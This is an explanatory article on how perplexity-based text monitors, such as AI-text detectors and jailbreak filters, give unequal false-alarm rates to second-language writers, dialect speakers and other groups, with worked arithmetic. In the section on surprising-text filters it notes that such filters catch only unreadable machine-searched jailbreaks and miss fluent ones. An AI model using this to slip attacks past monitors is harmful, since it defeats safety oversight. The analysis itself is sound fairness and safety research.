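# Unequal false alarms from likelihood-based text monitors across groups of writers

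## How a monitor scores text by likelihood

A likelihood-based text monitor judges a piece of writing by the probability a language model assigns to it. Some tools for detecting chatbot-written essays flag text that is very predictable, on the assumption that machine text is unusually predictable. Some filters for AI systems do the reverse and block prompts so improbable that a person is unlikely to have typed them. Both make mistakes, and these can affect some groups of writers more than others, because groups differ in how predictable their writing is to a language model.

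Most monitors that guard AI systems against misuse do not score likelihood in this way. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, describe the usual "guard model", a language model that screens what goes into and comes out of another one, as a classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict the word "safe" or "unsafe". OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (last updated May 2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching (comparing files with fingerprints of known material) and blocklists. It does not name likelihood scoring, though the list ends with "other automated systems", which could include it. An argument about predictable or unpredictable writing therefore applies to a safety system only if that system scores likelihood.

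### Tokens, surprisal and perplexity

A language model reads text as tokens, which Mueller's *Words, Morphemes, and Characters* (2026) defines as the model's units of input, usually smaller than words. A common word is often a single token, while a rare or misspelt one tends to break into several. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In a figure in Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after "So long and thanks for". A chatbot writes by drawing a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the step. A monitor instead takes existing text and looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next.

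The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of that probability. A token that was certain to come has a surprisal of zero, and the value climbs as the probability falls. To score a whole text one could multiply the probabilities of all its tokens, but as Jurafsky and Martin point out, the product shrinks with every added token, so a long text would look improbable merely for being long. Averaging removes this effect. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gave to the $k$-th token in view of the tokens before it. For a text of $N$ tokens, the mean surprisal is

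$$S = -\frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \cdots + \log p_N}{N},$$

and perplexity is its exponential, $\mathrm{PPL} = e^{S}$. Names vary: Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, call mean surprisal "entropy", as many papers do, and Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* uses "average negative log-likelihood". Low values mean predictable text and high values mean surprising text.

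For example, the sentence "The cat sat down." has five tokens, counting the full stop. The probabilities below are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Token | Probability given the tokens before it | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| cat | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| sat | 0.20 | 1.609 |
| down | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| . | 0.40 | 0.916 |

The surprisals add up to 9.210. Dividing by five gives a mean surprisal of 1.842, and $e^{1.842}$ gives a perplexity of about 6.3. The perplexity can also be calculated directly from the five probabilities. They multiply to 0.0001, and the fifth root of 1/0.0001 is about 6.3. A text in which every token had a probability of 1 in 6.3 would get the same score.

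Changing one word gives "The cat sat sideways." If "sideways" is a single token with a probability of 0.0005 and the other four probabilities stay the same, its surprisal is 7.601, the mean rises to 3.085 and the perplexity rises to about 21.9. One unexpected word can change the score of a short text this much, more than tripling the perplexity, because the mean is taken over so few tokens. In an essay of 500 tokens, the same substitution would raise the mean surprisal by only about 0.012.

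Perplexity always rises when mean surprisal rises, so the two rank any set of texts in the same order, and any cut-off on one has an exact equivalent on the other. Al Ali and colleagues prefer mean surprisal because its values roughly follow a bell curve.

The score also depends on the model and procedure used to compute it, so a perplexity of 12 means little unless both are known. A model trained on different data would give the same sentence different probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin add that perplexity is very sensitive to how text is split into tokens, so perplexities from models with different tokenizers are hard to compare. Al Ali and colleagues, who work on Czech, did not use the older model GPT-2 because it handles Czech poorly. They cut each document off at 512 tokens and ignored the predictions for the first 50, where the model has little context.

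### From a score to a flag

A score becomes a decision through a threshold, a fixed value $\tau$ that separates the texts a monitor flags from those it lets through. A monitor looking for predictable text flags when $S < \tau$; one looking for surprising text flags when $S > \tau$. The false positive rate is the share of harmless (or human-written) texts that the monitor flags:

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{harmless texts flagged}}{\text{all harmless texts}}.$$

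If 2,000 students write their own essays and a detector flags 40 of them, the rate is 2%.

The false positive rate is the share of human-written essays that a detector flags. People easily confuse it with the share of flags that are wrong. Suppose a detector flags 40 of 2,000 essays that students wrote themselves, a false positive rate of 2%. If there are also 100 chatbot essays and it catches 80, then 40 of its 120 flags, or a third, are wrong. If there are only 10 chatbot essays and it catches 8, then 40 of its 48 flags are wrong, though the false positive rate is still 2%.

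A threshold that catches more of the text it is meant to catch also flags more harmless text. Developers commonly calibrate the threshold by scoring a collection of texts and choosing a value that flags a share they can tolerate. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an Anthropic paper on defences against misuse, set thresholds for their classifiers so that the system would refuse 0.1% of exchanges in WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations. This refusal rate is not exactly a false alarm rate, since a few of those exchanges may deserve refusal, but the two are close where harmful requests are rare.

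A calibrated false positive rate holds for writers like those in the calibration sample. Population shift is a difference between the writers a monitor was calibrated on and the writers it is used on. For example, a university might buy a detector whose threshold was set using essays by native English speakers, then run it on essays by students writing in English as a second language. The software and threshold are the same, but harmless texts may score differently, and the advertised false positive rate may no longer apply. In *Jailbreak Protection*, the documentation for a set of perplexity checks, NVIDIA says it intends the checks for English only and expects significantly more false positives on other text, including code.

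### Four kinds of monitor

Monitors differ in what they flag, and the difference decides which harmless writers they put at risk.

A *predictable-text detector* flags text whose perplexity is too low. Many AI-text detectors work this way. Language models favour probable tokens when they generate text, so their output tends to have low perplexity when a similar model scores it. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) starts from this premise and adds measures of how surprisal fluctuates within a text, on the hypothesis that it varies more in human writing. Other detectors learn from labelled human and machine texts, using word counts or a retrained language model. Al Ali and colleagues also discuss these, along with commercial products whose methods are not public.

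A *surprising-text filter* flags text whose perplexity is too high. It is meant to catch jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give answers it is trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks come from an automatic search that strings together characters no person would write, so the resulting text is very improbable. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a 2025 paper on defences for Google's model, describes computing the perplexity of a prompt, or of successive stretches within it, and declining to respond when the value is high. This can work only against attacks that people cannot read, because a jailbreak in fluent English has ordinary perplexity. The filter can also flag harmless text, because code, web addresses and mathematics may naturally have high perplexity.

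An *anomaly monitor* flags text that lies too far from a collection of normal examples. This distance, the text's anomaly score, need not involve likelihood. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) uses a model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes a prompt. At each layer, the method finds the prompt's nearest neighbours in a fixed bank of harmless prompts. An outlier detector trained only on harmless prompts then flags the prompt if its sequence of neighbours is unusual. A developer can build this kind of monitor without any examples of attacks, but the choice of "normal" examples matters a great deal, because a harmless prompt unlike anything in the bank may look like an attack.

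A *trained safety classifier* flags text that resembles what people have labelled as harmful. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, give the arithmetic for a typical one. The guard model reads the text and produces a raw score $z$ for each of two possible verdicts, which the program converts into a probability:

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}.$$

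The monitor flags the text if $p_{\text{unsafe}} \geq \tau$. Like perplexity, $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ comes from a language model's next-token probabilities, but it is the probability of the verdict "unsafe", whereas perplexity measures the probability of the writer's own words. So $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ can be low for a very odd sentence and high for a very ordinary one.

The rule that turns such probabilities into a flag can be more complex than a single comparison. The classifier in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) gives a probability at every token of a chatbot's response. The design combines two conditions because a single threshold would flag isolated spikes, while a rule requiring a long run of high values would miss a harmful answer only a few tokens long.

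Lek and colleagues built an exception that does use the likelihood of the text. Their LLaDA-Guard estimates how probable the text is on the assumption that it is unsafe, does the same on the assumption that it is safe, and takes the difference:

$$s = \log p(\text{text} \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log p(\text{text} \mid \text{safe}).$$

A positive $s$ means unsafe. The subtraction matters for unusual writers because it cancels any effect of their style that lowers both log-likelihoods equally, which a perplexity filter cannot do. If a plain prompt has log-likelihoods of −410 and −400, then $s = -10$ and the verdict is safe. A harmless prompt in unfamiliar spelling might have −610 and −600, which also gives $s = -10$. Whether unusual writing lowers both terms equally depends on the examples from which the model learned each label.

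The first two kinds of monitor tend to raise false alarms about opposite kinds of writer. If two people's harmless texts usually score like the two cat sentences, at perplexities of 6.3 and 21.9, a detector that flags everything below 8 would flag only the first person's texts, while a filter that flags everything above 20 would flag only the second's. So if a group suffers many false alarms from AI-text detectors because its writing is predictable, that is no reason to expect many from a jailbreak filter, and if anything is a reason to expect fewer. The two risks need not be equally large, since a filter's designer can set the threshold so high that hardly any ordinary prose reaches it. Anomaly monitors, like surprising-text filters, tend to wrongly flag unusual writers, although "unusual" there means unlike the chosen examples. For a trained classifier, perplexity alone does not determine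 which writers are wrongly flagged, because the errors depend on what the labelled examples taught it to associate with harm.

### What a flag can lead to

The mildest consequence of a flag is a second automated check. In one version of the system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a classifier that takes little compute screens everything and passes about a tenth of traffic to a more accurate one. A flag at the first stage does not by itself cause a refusal, so the designers can tolerate many false ones. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for prompts in Bangla, refuses a prompt when the probability of "unsafe" reaches 0.43, sends the remaining doubtful cases to review, and allows the rest.

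According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, a detection on ChatGPT typically leads to a warning or a blocked response, and in very limited circumstances to a ban. In more serious cases, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff read the flagged conversation in context, partly because automated systems may miss intent or nuance. They can dismiss the case, pass it on for deeper investigation or close the account, and the company notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

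Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans for January to June 2026. These figures cover every kind of violation, including breaches of the company's rules on supported regions, so nobody can calculate a false positive rate for text monitors from them.

In education, a flag can become an accusation of cheating. *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, guidance from the law firm Steptoe, describes a case at Adelphi University in New York, where the detection service Turnitin gave a student's essay an AI score of 100%. After a hearing, the university recorded a violation of its integrity code. The student lost an internal appeal and sued. Newsday reported that the university defended Turnitin in court papers as reliable and accurate, and said the professor had also considered the essay's content and other factors.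 On January 28, 2026, the court rejected the finding against the student.

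## Why some writers are more predictable to a language model than others

A text can have high surprisal because it is unusual or because the model failed to anticipate predictable words, as *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (2019) points out. So a group of writers can score high because its members write inventively or because the model was trained on little writing like theirs. Vocabulary, errors, dialect, the tokenizer and genre all affect the score, but not all in the same direction.

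### Small vocabulary and stock phrases

A writer with a small vocabulary tends to choose words that many other writers would also choose, and a language model gives these words high probability. For example, after "The results were very", a model might give "good" a probability of 0.15 and "heartening" a probability of 0.001 (these numbers are invented). The surprisals are then 1.90 and 6.91, so choosing "good" lowers the total by about 5. Fifty such choices would lower the mean surprisal of a 500-token essay by 0.50. Repetition also lowers it, because a phrase that has already appeared usually becomes more probable.

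*Style as a Confound* (2026) cites several linguistic studies that link second-language English to less varied vocabulary, simpler syntax and more repetition. An experiment in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) tested the effect of vocabulary more directly by having ChatGPT rewrite essays by American eighth-graders with simpler word choices, as if a non-native speaker had written them. The perplexity of the essays fell significantly.

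This comparison keeps the pupil and the topic the same, but ChatGPT's own wording tends to be predictable, so part of the fall may come from the machine rewriting rather than from the simpler words. In the same experiment, AI-text detectors flagged fewer second-language essays after ChatGPT gave them a richer vocabulary, so a machine rewrite does not always make an essay look more like machine text.

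Reports that detectors wrongly flag a group do not show that the group writes predictably. There is anecdotal evidence that people and detectors mistake autistic writing for machine text. But according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), nobody has claimed that autistic writers' text has low perplexity, as researchers have claimed about second-language writers' text.

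### Spelling and grammar errors

Errors make a text harder for a language model to predict, which raises its score. Al Ali and colleagues examined individual tokens in Czech texts by second-language writers. When the tokenizer split a correctly spelt word into pieces, the first piece was often hard to predict, but the rest were easy. In misspelt words, even the later pieces had low probability.

A spelling mistake can raise a word's surprisal. Suppose a tokenizer splits "environment" into "environ" and "ment", and a model gives them probabilities of 0.01 and 0.95. Their surprisals add up to 4.66 nats. If the writer leaves out an "n", the pieces might be "enviro" and "ment", with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.05, and the total rises to 9.90 nats. Grammatical errors can also raise surprisal. After "she has", a model gives "go" a much lower probability than "gone".

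A writer can have a small vocabulary, which lowers mean surprisal, and also make many errors, which raise it. In the 500-token essay, fifty plain words lowered the mean by 0.50. If each misspelling adds 5.25 to the total surprisal, as in the "environment" example, 20 misspellings would leave the mean 0.29 below where it would have been with neither feature, and 80 would leave it 0.34 above.

### Second-language writers of Czech and English

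The balance seems to differ between languages. Al Ali and colleagues used one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, to score essays in Czech and the English essays from a 2023 study of AI-text detectors by Liang and colleagues. The English set consists of essays by Chinese students for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and school essays by American eighth-graders.

| Writers | Essays | Mean surprisal | Standard deviation |
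|---|---|---|---|
| Second-language writers of Czech | 450 | 3.48 | 0.57 |
| Native Czech pupils | 450 | 3.19 | 0.49 |
| Proficient second-language writers of Czech | 29 | 2.97 | 0.36 |
| Native Czech pupils aged 16 to 18 | 29 | 2.85 | 0.22 |
| Second-language writers of English (TOEFL) | 91 | 2.50 | 0.39 |
| American eighth-graders | 88 | 2.99 | 0.44 |

Second-language essays were more predictable than native ones in English, with a perplexity of about 12 against 20, but less predictable in Czech, at about 32 against 24. The groups overlap in both languages, since the gap is about half a standard deviation in Czech and a little more than one in English. Among the more advanced writers of Czech, the gap of 0.12 was not statistically significant, though with 29 essays in each group the study could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

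Al Ali and colleagues attribute the reversal to the two effects above. A limited vocabulary lowers the mean surprisal of second-language writing, and grammar errors raise it. The researchers suggest that vocabulary matters more in English and errors matter more in Czech, because Czech has more complex morphology. Its words change form in many ways, which gives learners more chances to make mistakes.

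The explanation is plausible, and another comparison supports it. Proficient second-language writers of Czech scored well below the larger, less advanced group, as expected if errors had been raising the scores. *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring* (2025) describes a similar finding by Cong (2025), that surprisal falls as second-language proficiency rises. Cong's scores came from BERT, which fills in missing words using the text on both sides, so they are not the same quantity as the mean surprisal used here. Still, more proficient writers usually have larger vocabularies, which should raise surprisal. If surprisal falls anyway, the reduction in errors probably outweighs the extra variety.

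Correcting the errors in the Czech essays and scoring them again would be a more decisive test, but Al Ali and colleagues instead inspected selected texts token by token. Age may also matter. The native pupils in the larger Czech sample, who included children from the fifth grade up, scored 0.34 higher than the natives aged 16 to 18. American eighth-graders are about 13 or 14, younger than most people who take TOEFL, so part of the English gap may come from comparing children with older students. The two English groups also wrote for different purposes.

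The Czech result shows that second-language writing is not always low in surprisal. The same study found no systematic bias against second-language writers in three kinds of Czech detector.

### Dialect forms that are rare in training data

A person can write in a dialect without any errors and still score high. In African American Vernacular English (AAVE), "he be working" follows a regular rule and means that he works habitually. But a model that learned mostly from text with "he is" and "he was" will give "be" a low probability after "he".

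Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, measured the effect with pairs of texts that have the same meaning, one in Standard American English (SAE) and the other in a dialect. For each pair, Yang divided the perplexity of the dialect text by that of the SAE text:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{dialect}}}{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{SAE}}} = e^{\,S_{\text{dialect}} - S_{\text{SAE}}}.$$

A ratio of 2 means the dialect text has twice the perplexity. Yang took the median over all pairs for each model, then the median over models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The last column below converts each ratio into a difference in mean surprisal, for comparison with the Czech and English gaps of 0.29 and 0.49.

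| Dialect | Where the dialect text came from | Perplexity ratio to SAE | Difference in mean surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singaporean English | Rules applied to SAE text | 4.92 | 1.59 |
| Indian English | Rules applied to SAE text | 3.99 | 1.38 |
| AAVE | Rules applied to SAE text | 3.13 | 1.14 |
| Appalachian English | Rules applied to SAE text | 2.10 | 0.74 |
| Chicano English | Rules applied to SAE text | 1.46 | 0.38 |
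| AAVE | Real tweets, which people rewrote in SAE | 2.89 | 1.06 |
| AAVE | Reasoning problems, which AAVE speakers rewrote from SAE | 1.65 | 0.50 |

A program, rather than speakers of the dialects, produced the texts for the first five rows by applying grammatical rules to SAE passages from a question-answering dataset. Such a program may use a dialect feature more often than a speaker would, or combine features that seldom occur together. The order of the five dialects could therefore reflect the rules as much as the way people write. For Singaporean, Indian, Appalachian and Chicano English, the study has no figures from real speakers for comparison.

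The evidence for AAVE is better because two of the three comparisons use text written by people. In those two, the ratio varies considerably with the kind of text, from 2.89 for tweets to 1.65 for reasoning problems. The tweets probably contain slang and casual spelling that the people rewriting them tidied up, so the higher ratio may partly measure informality. Both versions of the reasoning problems share numbers, names and technical wording, which limits how much they can differ.

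For comparison, Yang also replaced 5% of the characters in the SAE texts at random. This gave a ratio of 3.08 on the question-answering passages, about the same as rule-generated AAVE, and 1.36 on the reasoning problems, less than the 1.65 for AAVE. A well-formed AAVE text can therefore have a perplexity similar to that of an SAE text full of typing errors.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gives a second measurement, from real tweets. The researchers used Google's Gemini to translate tweets in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) into Standard American English (SAE), then scored both versions with six models. Perplexities ranged from 67.7 to 142.8 for AAVE and from 15.5 to 56.3 for SAE, and each model's AAVE figure was 2.4 to 5.1 times its SAE figure. These ratios probably overstate the effect of dialect, because Gemini wrote the SAE versions and machine-written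 text tends to be predictable. The paper also found that, even when the preceding words were in AAVE, all six models gave lower perplexity to an SAE continuation than to an AAVE one, so a few words of AAVE were not enough to remove the gap.

Researchers usually attribute these gaps to the scarcity of dialect text in training data. This explanation is plausible, but none of the comparisons above tested it by varying the amount of dialect text in training.

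Larger models have not removed the gap. In 2021 language models of every size tested, perplexity was higher on tweets classified as African American English than on tweets classified as white-aligned, and it fell at roughly the same rate on both sets as models grew. The tweets were not matched for meaning, so the two sets may have differed in topic as well as dialect. Yang found the gap again with matched reasoning problems. In nine models with between 1 and 12 billion parameters, mean surprisal was 0.47 to 0.66 higher for African American English.

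Evidence on social class is weaker. Cercas Curry, Talat and colleagues (2024), in *Classist Tools*, labelled the characters in 19 films and television shows by class and race, then scored their dialogue with three language models. Among American shows, mean perplexity was 329 for lower-class Black characters and 260 for middle- and upper-class Black characters. For white characters, it was 275 for the lower-class group and 206 for the group labelled "middle, upper", but 302 for the upper-class group.

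This uneven pattern may have more to do with the shows than with class. The only American show labelled simply as upper-class and white was *Arrested Development*, a comedy with distinctive dialogue, and the only one in the Black middle- and upper-class group was *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air*. The lines are also scripted and often short, and perplexity varied greatly from line to line. The study gives a reason to measure how perplexity differs by social class among real writers, but it does not show how large the difference would be.

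### How the tokenizer splits words

Perplexity is an average per token, so it can fall because a tokenizer divides the same text into more pieces. In the dialect study, Yang also translated the SAE question-answering passages into other languages with Google Translate. The ratio of the translation's perplexity to that of the English original was 0.42 for Hindi and 0.24 for Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. The difference in tokenization made the models appear to predict Khmer far better than English, although they had surely learned from much less Khmer text.

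This happens because computers use more bytes, the basic units of storage, for characters in some scripts than in others. An unaccented English letter takes one byte. A character in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, takes two or three according to *Tokka-Bench* (2026), and a Khmer character typically takes three. A tokenizer may have to break a word in a less familiar script into characters or even bytes. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) explains that the text then has many more tokens. Dividing the total surprisal by this larger number makes the perplexity artificially low.

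Many of the extra tokens are also easy to predict. Every Khmer letter begins with the same byte, and its second byte has only two possible values, so most of the uncertainty is in the third. Suppose a model gives the three bytes of a letter probabilities of 0.98, 0.90 and 0.05, for a combined probability of 0.0441 and a total surprisal of 3.12. If the tokenizer had treated the letter as one token with the same probability, the letter's perplexity would be 22.7. With three tokens, the mean surprisal is 1.04 and the perplexity is 2.8, even though the model has predicted the letter equally well.

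*Apples to Apples?* compared 50 small models, covering ten languages and five vocabulary sizes, trained on texts with the same content in every language. Texts split into more tokens tended to have lower perplexity, with a rank correlation of −0.93 (−1 is a perfect inverse relation). The relation became weak and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used each sentence's total surprisal, without dividing by the number of tokens.

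Even within one language, the same sentences can be harder for a language model to predict in one writing system than in another. In *The Script Tax*, Dixit and Dixit (2026) compared the same sentences in two writing systems, one of which needed almost seven tokens per word and the other just over two. They warn that loss per token can be deceptively low for the version split into more tokens. Measured per character, that version was 20% harder to predict for one model and 47% harder for another. Some of the extra difficulty could come from damaged text, because converting a text to the other writing system and back left errors amounting to 31% of its characters.

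Small design choices in a tokenizer can have large effects. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) fixed a flaw in the rule a tokenizer used to first divide text, which affected Nepali in Devanagari script. After the fix, the same number of tokens covered about three times as much text. A fair comparison between tokenizers therefore needs a denominator that does not depend on how the text was split, such as the number of characters. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) traces this principle to earlier work. Even character counts can mislead across languages, because scripts differ in how many characters they need for the same content.

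Splitting does not explain every translation score. According to *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023), languages in the Latin alphabet need substantially fewer tokens than those in most other scripts, yet Yang's French translations had a ratio of 0.64. Google Translate may have helped lower the French score by producing conventional wording. Yoruba, a West African language also written in the Latin alphabet, had a ratio of 1.38. For Yoruba, unfamiliarity seems to have outweighed whatever lowered the French score.

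Within English, tokenization accounts for much less of the difference in predictability. A tokenizer may split "buildin'" into three tokens and keep "building" as one, but the AAVE tweets had only about 0.07 more tokens per word than their SAE versions. The rule-generated Indian and Singaporean texts used fewer tokens than SAE and still had the highest perplexity ratios of the five dialects. One possible reason is that these varieties can leave out words such as "the" and "is", which are usually easy to predict, and omitting them raises perplexity.

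Yang then tested whether splitting text differently would remove the gap between AAVE and SAE. Nine models read the reasoning problems one character at a time instead of in their usual tokens. The experiment measured entropy in a stricter sense than mean surprisal, as how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, regardless of which one actually follows. Entropy was higher for the AAVE version in 93% of pairs, whether the models read the usual tokens or single characters.

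The entropy gap changed, but not consistently. Yang's introduction describes it as narrower with single characters, but the detailed results show no systematic narrowing. The gap in correct answers widened in five models and narrowed in four. So the way these models split words in a prompt does not fully account for the dialect gap. The experiment could not rule out an effect of splitting during training, because all nine models were trained on ordinary tokens.

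### Genre

The kind of text can affect predictability more than who wrote it. Al Ali and colleagues scored several kinds of human-written Czech with the same model.

| Human-written Czech text | Mean surprisal |
|---|---|
| Thesis abstracts, 2020–2021 | 2.34 |
| Wikipedia articles | 2.40 |
| Online news | 2.82 |
| Native pupils' essays | 3.19 |
| National corpus (mostly news and magazines, with non-fiction and fiction) | 3.30 |

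The abstracts scored 0.85 below the pupils' essays, almost three times the gap between second-language writers and native pupils. They also scored close to machine text. Passages that GPT-4o wrote to continue samples from the national corpus had a mean of 2.14. The abstracts date from before ChatGPT, so its use cannot explain their low score. The set phrases and fixed order of topics in academic abstracts may be enough to explain it. For Wikipedia and online news, the researchers suggest that the model had probably seen similar text in training.

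Comparing groups can be misleading if their samples contain different kinds of text. If one group's sample consisted of thesis abstracts and the other's of personal essays, the first group would probably seem more predictable even if both groups wrote the same way when given the same task.

### Atypical writing and low-entropy writing

Writing is atypical if it differs from some body of text taken as normal. It is low-entropy if a particular model predicts its tokens well, so that their mean surprisal is low. Atypical writing can have high or low surprisal. An AAVE tweet and a Khmer translation both differ from most of the text a model learned from, but the tweet has high surprisal and the translation has low surprisal per token. A Czech thesis abstract is typical of its genre and also has low surprisal.

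Second-language writers scored below native pupils in English but above them in Czech, so a developer who knows only that a group writes in a second language cannot tell whether its texts will score high or low. To find out, the developer would have to score the group's writing with the monitor's own model, in the language and genre the monitor will check.

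## How one threshold produces unequal false alarm rates

When two groups' scores have different distributions, simple arithmetic means that the same threshold will usually flag different shares of their harmless texts. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) makes this point about risk scores in automated decisions generally. It argues that it is hard to tell from a gap in error rates whether a decision rule discriminates or the groups' scores differ.

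### From mean and spread to a false positive rate

Suppose the mean surprisal of a group's harmless texts follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The threshold $\tau$ then lies $(\tau-\mu)/\sigma$ standard deviations from the group's average. The function $\Phi$ gives the share of a normal distribution below any such distance; for example, $\Phi(-1.645) = 0.05$. The false positive rates of a predictable-text detector, which flags low scores, and a surprising-text filter, which flags high ones, are

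$$\text{detector: } \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau-\mu}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{filter: } 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau-\mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

Now let a developer calibrate the monitor on a reference group, the group used for comparison, with mean $\mu_R$ and standard deviation $\sigma_R$. To flag 5% of that group, the developer puts the threshold $z = 1.645$ standard deviations from its mean. For 1% the value of $z$ is 2.326, and for 0.1% it is 3.090. The focal group, the one that may be at a disadvantage, has its own standard deviation $\sigma_F$. Its false positive rate is

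$$\mathrm{FPR}_F = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d - z\,\sigma_R}{\sigma_F}\right),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two means, positive if the focal group lies on the side that the monitor flags and negative if it lies on the other.

For example, in the English essay scores published by Al Ali and colleagues, native pupils had a mean of 2.99 and a standard deviation of 0.44, while second-language writers had a mean of 2.50 and a standard deviation of 0.39. A predictable-text detector that flags 5% of the native essays must use a threshold of $2.99 - 1.645 \times 0.44 = 2.266$. That threshold is 0.60 standard deviations below the second-language mean, so the detector would flag about 27% of the second-language essays.

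In Czech, second-language writers scored higher than native pupils (3.48 against 3.19, with standard deviations of 0.57 and 0.49), so the surprising-text filter would flag a larger share of their essays than of native pupils'. The table gives both cases. All its rates are illustrations calculated from the means and standard deviations, not measurements of any real monitor.

| Monitor and language | Native essays flagged | Second-language essays flagged | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
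|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable-text detector, English | 5% | 27% | 22 | 5.5 |
| Predictable-text detector, English | 1% | 8.6% | 7.6 | 8.6 |
| Predictable-text detector, English | 0.1% | 1.3% | 1.2 | 13 |
| Surprising-text filter, Czech | 5% | 18% | 13 | 3.7 |
| Surprising-text filter, Czech | 1% | 6.8% | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| Surprising-text filter, Czech | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.5 | 16 |

Swapping the monitors would produce fewer false alarms for second-language writers than for native writers. In English, a surprising-text filter that flags 5% of native essays would flag about 0.1% of second-language essays. In Czech, a predictable-text detector that flags 5% of native essays would flag about 2.7% of second-language essays.

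A wider spread can raise a group's false alarm rate with both kinds of monitor. The 29 proficient second-language writers of Czech had a mean of 2.97 and a standard deviation of 0.36, against 2.85 and 0.22 for native pupils aged 16 to 18. If each monitor were set to flag 5% of the native essays, the detector would flag about 9% of the second-language essays and the filter about 25%. The standard deviations are uncertain with so few essays, but an audit that compares only group averages can miss this kind of disparity.

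The English figures are also uncertain because they rest on 91 second-language and 88 native essays. Sampling error in the difference between the means alone could put the 27% anywhere from about 18% to 39%. The 0.1% rows are extrapolations, since a sample of 88 essays would rarely contain even one that extreme. They assume the normal curve holds far from the average, where it often fails. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) found that a normal curve closely fit the average log-probability of a text, which is mean surprisal with the sign reversed. But it fit poorly in the tails for Binoculars, a detector that compares perplexity across two models. A threshold that should have flagged 5% of human texts under the normal curve flagged only 1.1% to 3.2%.

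The false positive rates of real detectors also change when the text changes. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) set thresholds for eight detectors so that each flagged at most 5% of the human texts in one collection. With the same thresholds, the detectors flagged between 3.87% and 30.20% of the human texts in a second collection. The detector that uses plain average log-probability had the lowest rate, so new text does not always lead to more false alarms. However, that detector also caught only 6.88% of the AI-written texts. The collections differed in subject matter and sources, so the test shows that thresholds transfer badly in general, but it does not show how they treat particular groups of writers.

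### Stricter thresholds

In the English example, moving from a 5% to a 0.1% threshold cuts the gap in false alarm rates between second-language and native writers from 22 percentage points to 1.2. Among 1,000 second-language writers, the number wrongly flagged falls from about 274 to 13. But the ratio of the two rates rises from 5.5 to 13, so a second-language writer is 13 times as likely as a native writer to be wrongly flagged.

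The ratio rises because the tail of a normal curve shrinks by a larger proportion with each equal step away from the mean. The stricter threshold is further from the native mean than from the second-language mean, so it removes a larger proportion of the native false alarms. With heavier tails, the ratio might not rise. If the tails shrank exponentially, for example, shifting one group's scores would multiply its false positive rate by the same factor at every strict threshold.

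Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, measured how the choice of threshold affects a trained AI-text detector's false alarms. When the threshold allowed 1% false alarms on a reference collection of human text, the detector flagged 40% of formal essays by native English-speaking students. A stricter threshold, which still caught 90% of AI text of a familiar kind, reduced this to 5.5%. A detector's bias in percentage points therefore means little unless the threshold is also reported. The disadvantaged writers here were native speakers, whose formal prose Smirnov describes as highly predictable.

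A threshold can also be so badly placed that the detector falsely flags nearly everyone. In *Style as a Confound*, a log-likelihood detector with its default settings flagged 99.8% of academic manuscripts that non-native writers of English had produced before ChatGPT existed. The study had no native comparison group, but no other group's false alarm rate could be much higher. A small gap between groups would not be reassuring either, because it would mean that the detector flagged nearly everyone in both.

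### A small group in a large average

A monitor's overall false positive rate is the average of the groups' rates, weighted by how many harmless texts each group writes. A small group therefore has little effect on the overall rate, even if the monitor flags a large share of that group's harmless texts.

Suppose a filter that flags surprising text screens 100,000 harmless Czech texts. Native writers supply 95,000 of them, and the filter wrongly flags 1%, or 950. Second-language writers supply the other 5,000, and the filter wrongly flags 6.8%, or 340. The overall false alarm rate is 1.29%, which an operator who expected 1% might not notice is higher. Yet second-language writers receive 26% of the false alarms while supplying 5% of the texts.

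Including second-language writers in the calibration sample in proportion to the group's size helps only a little. If the developer raises the threshold until the overall false alarm rate is 1%, their false alarm rate falls from 6.8% to about 5.7%, while the rate for native writers falls to about 0.75%. When the overall rate is 1%, a group that writes 5% of the harmless texts can have any false alarm rate from zero to 20%.

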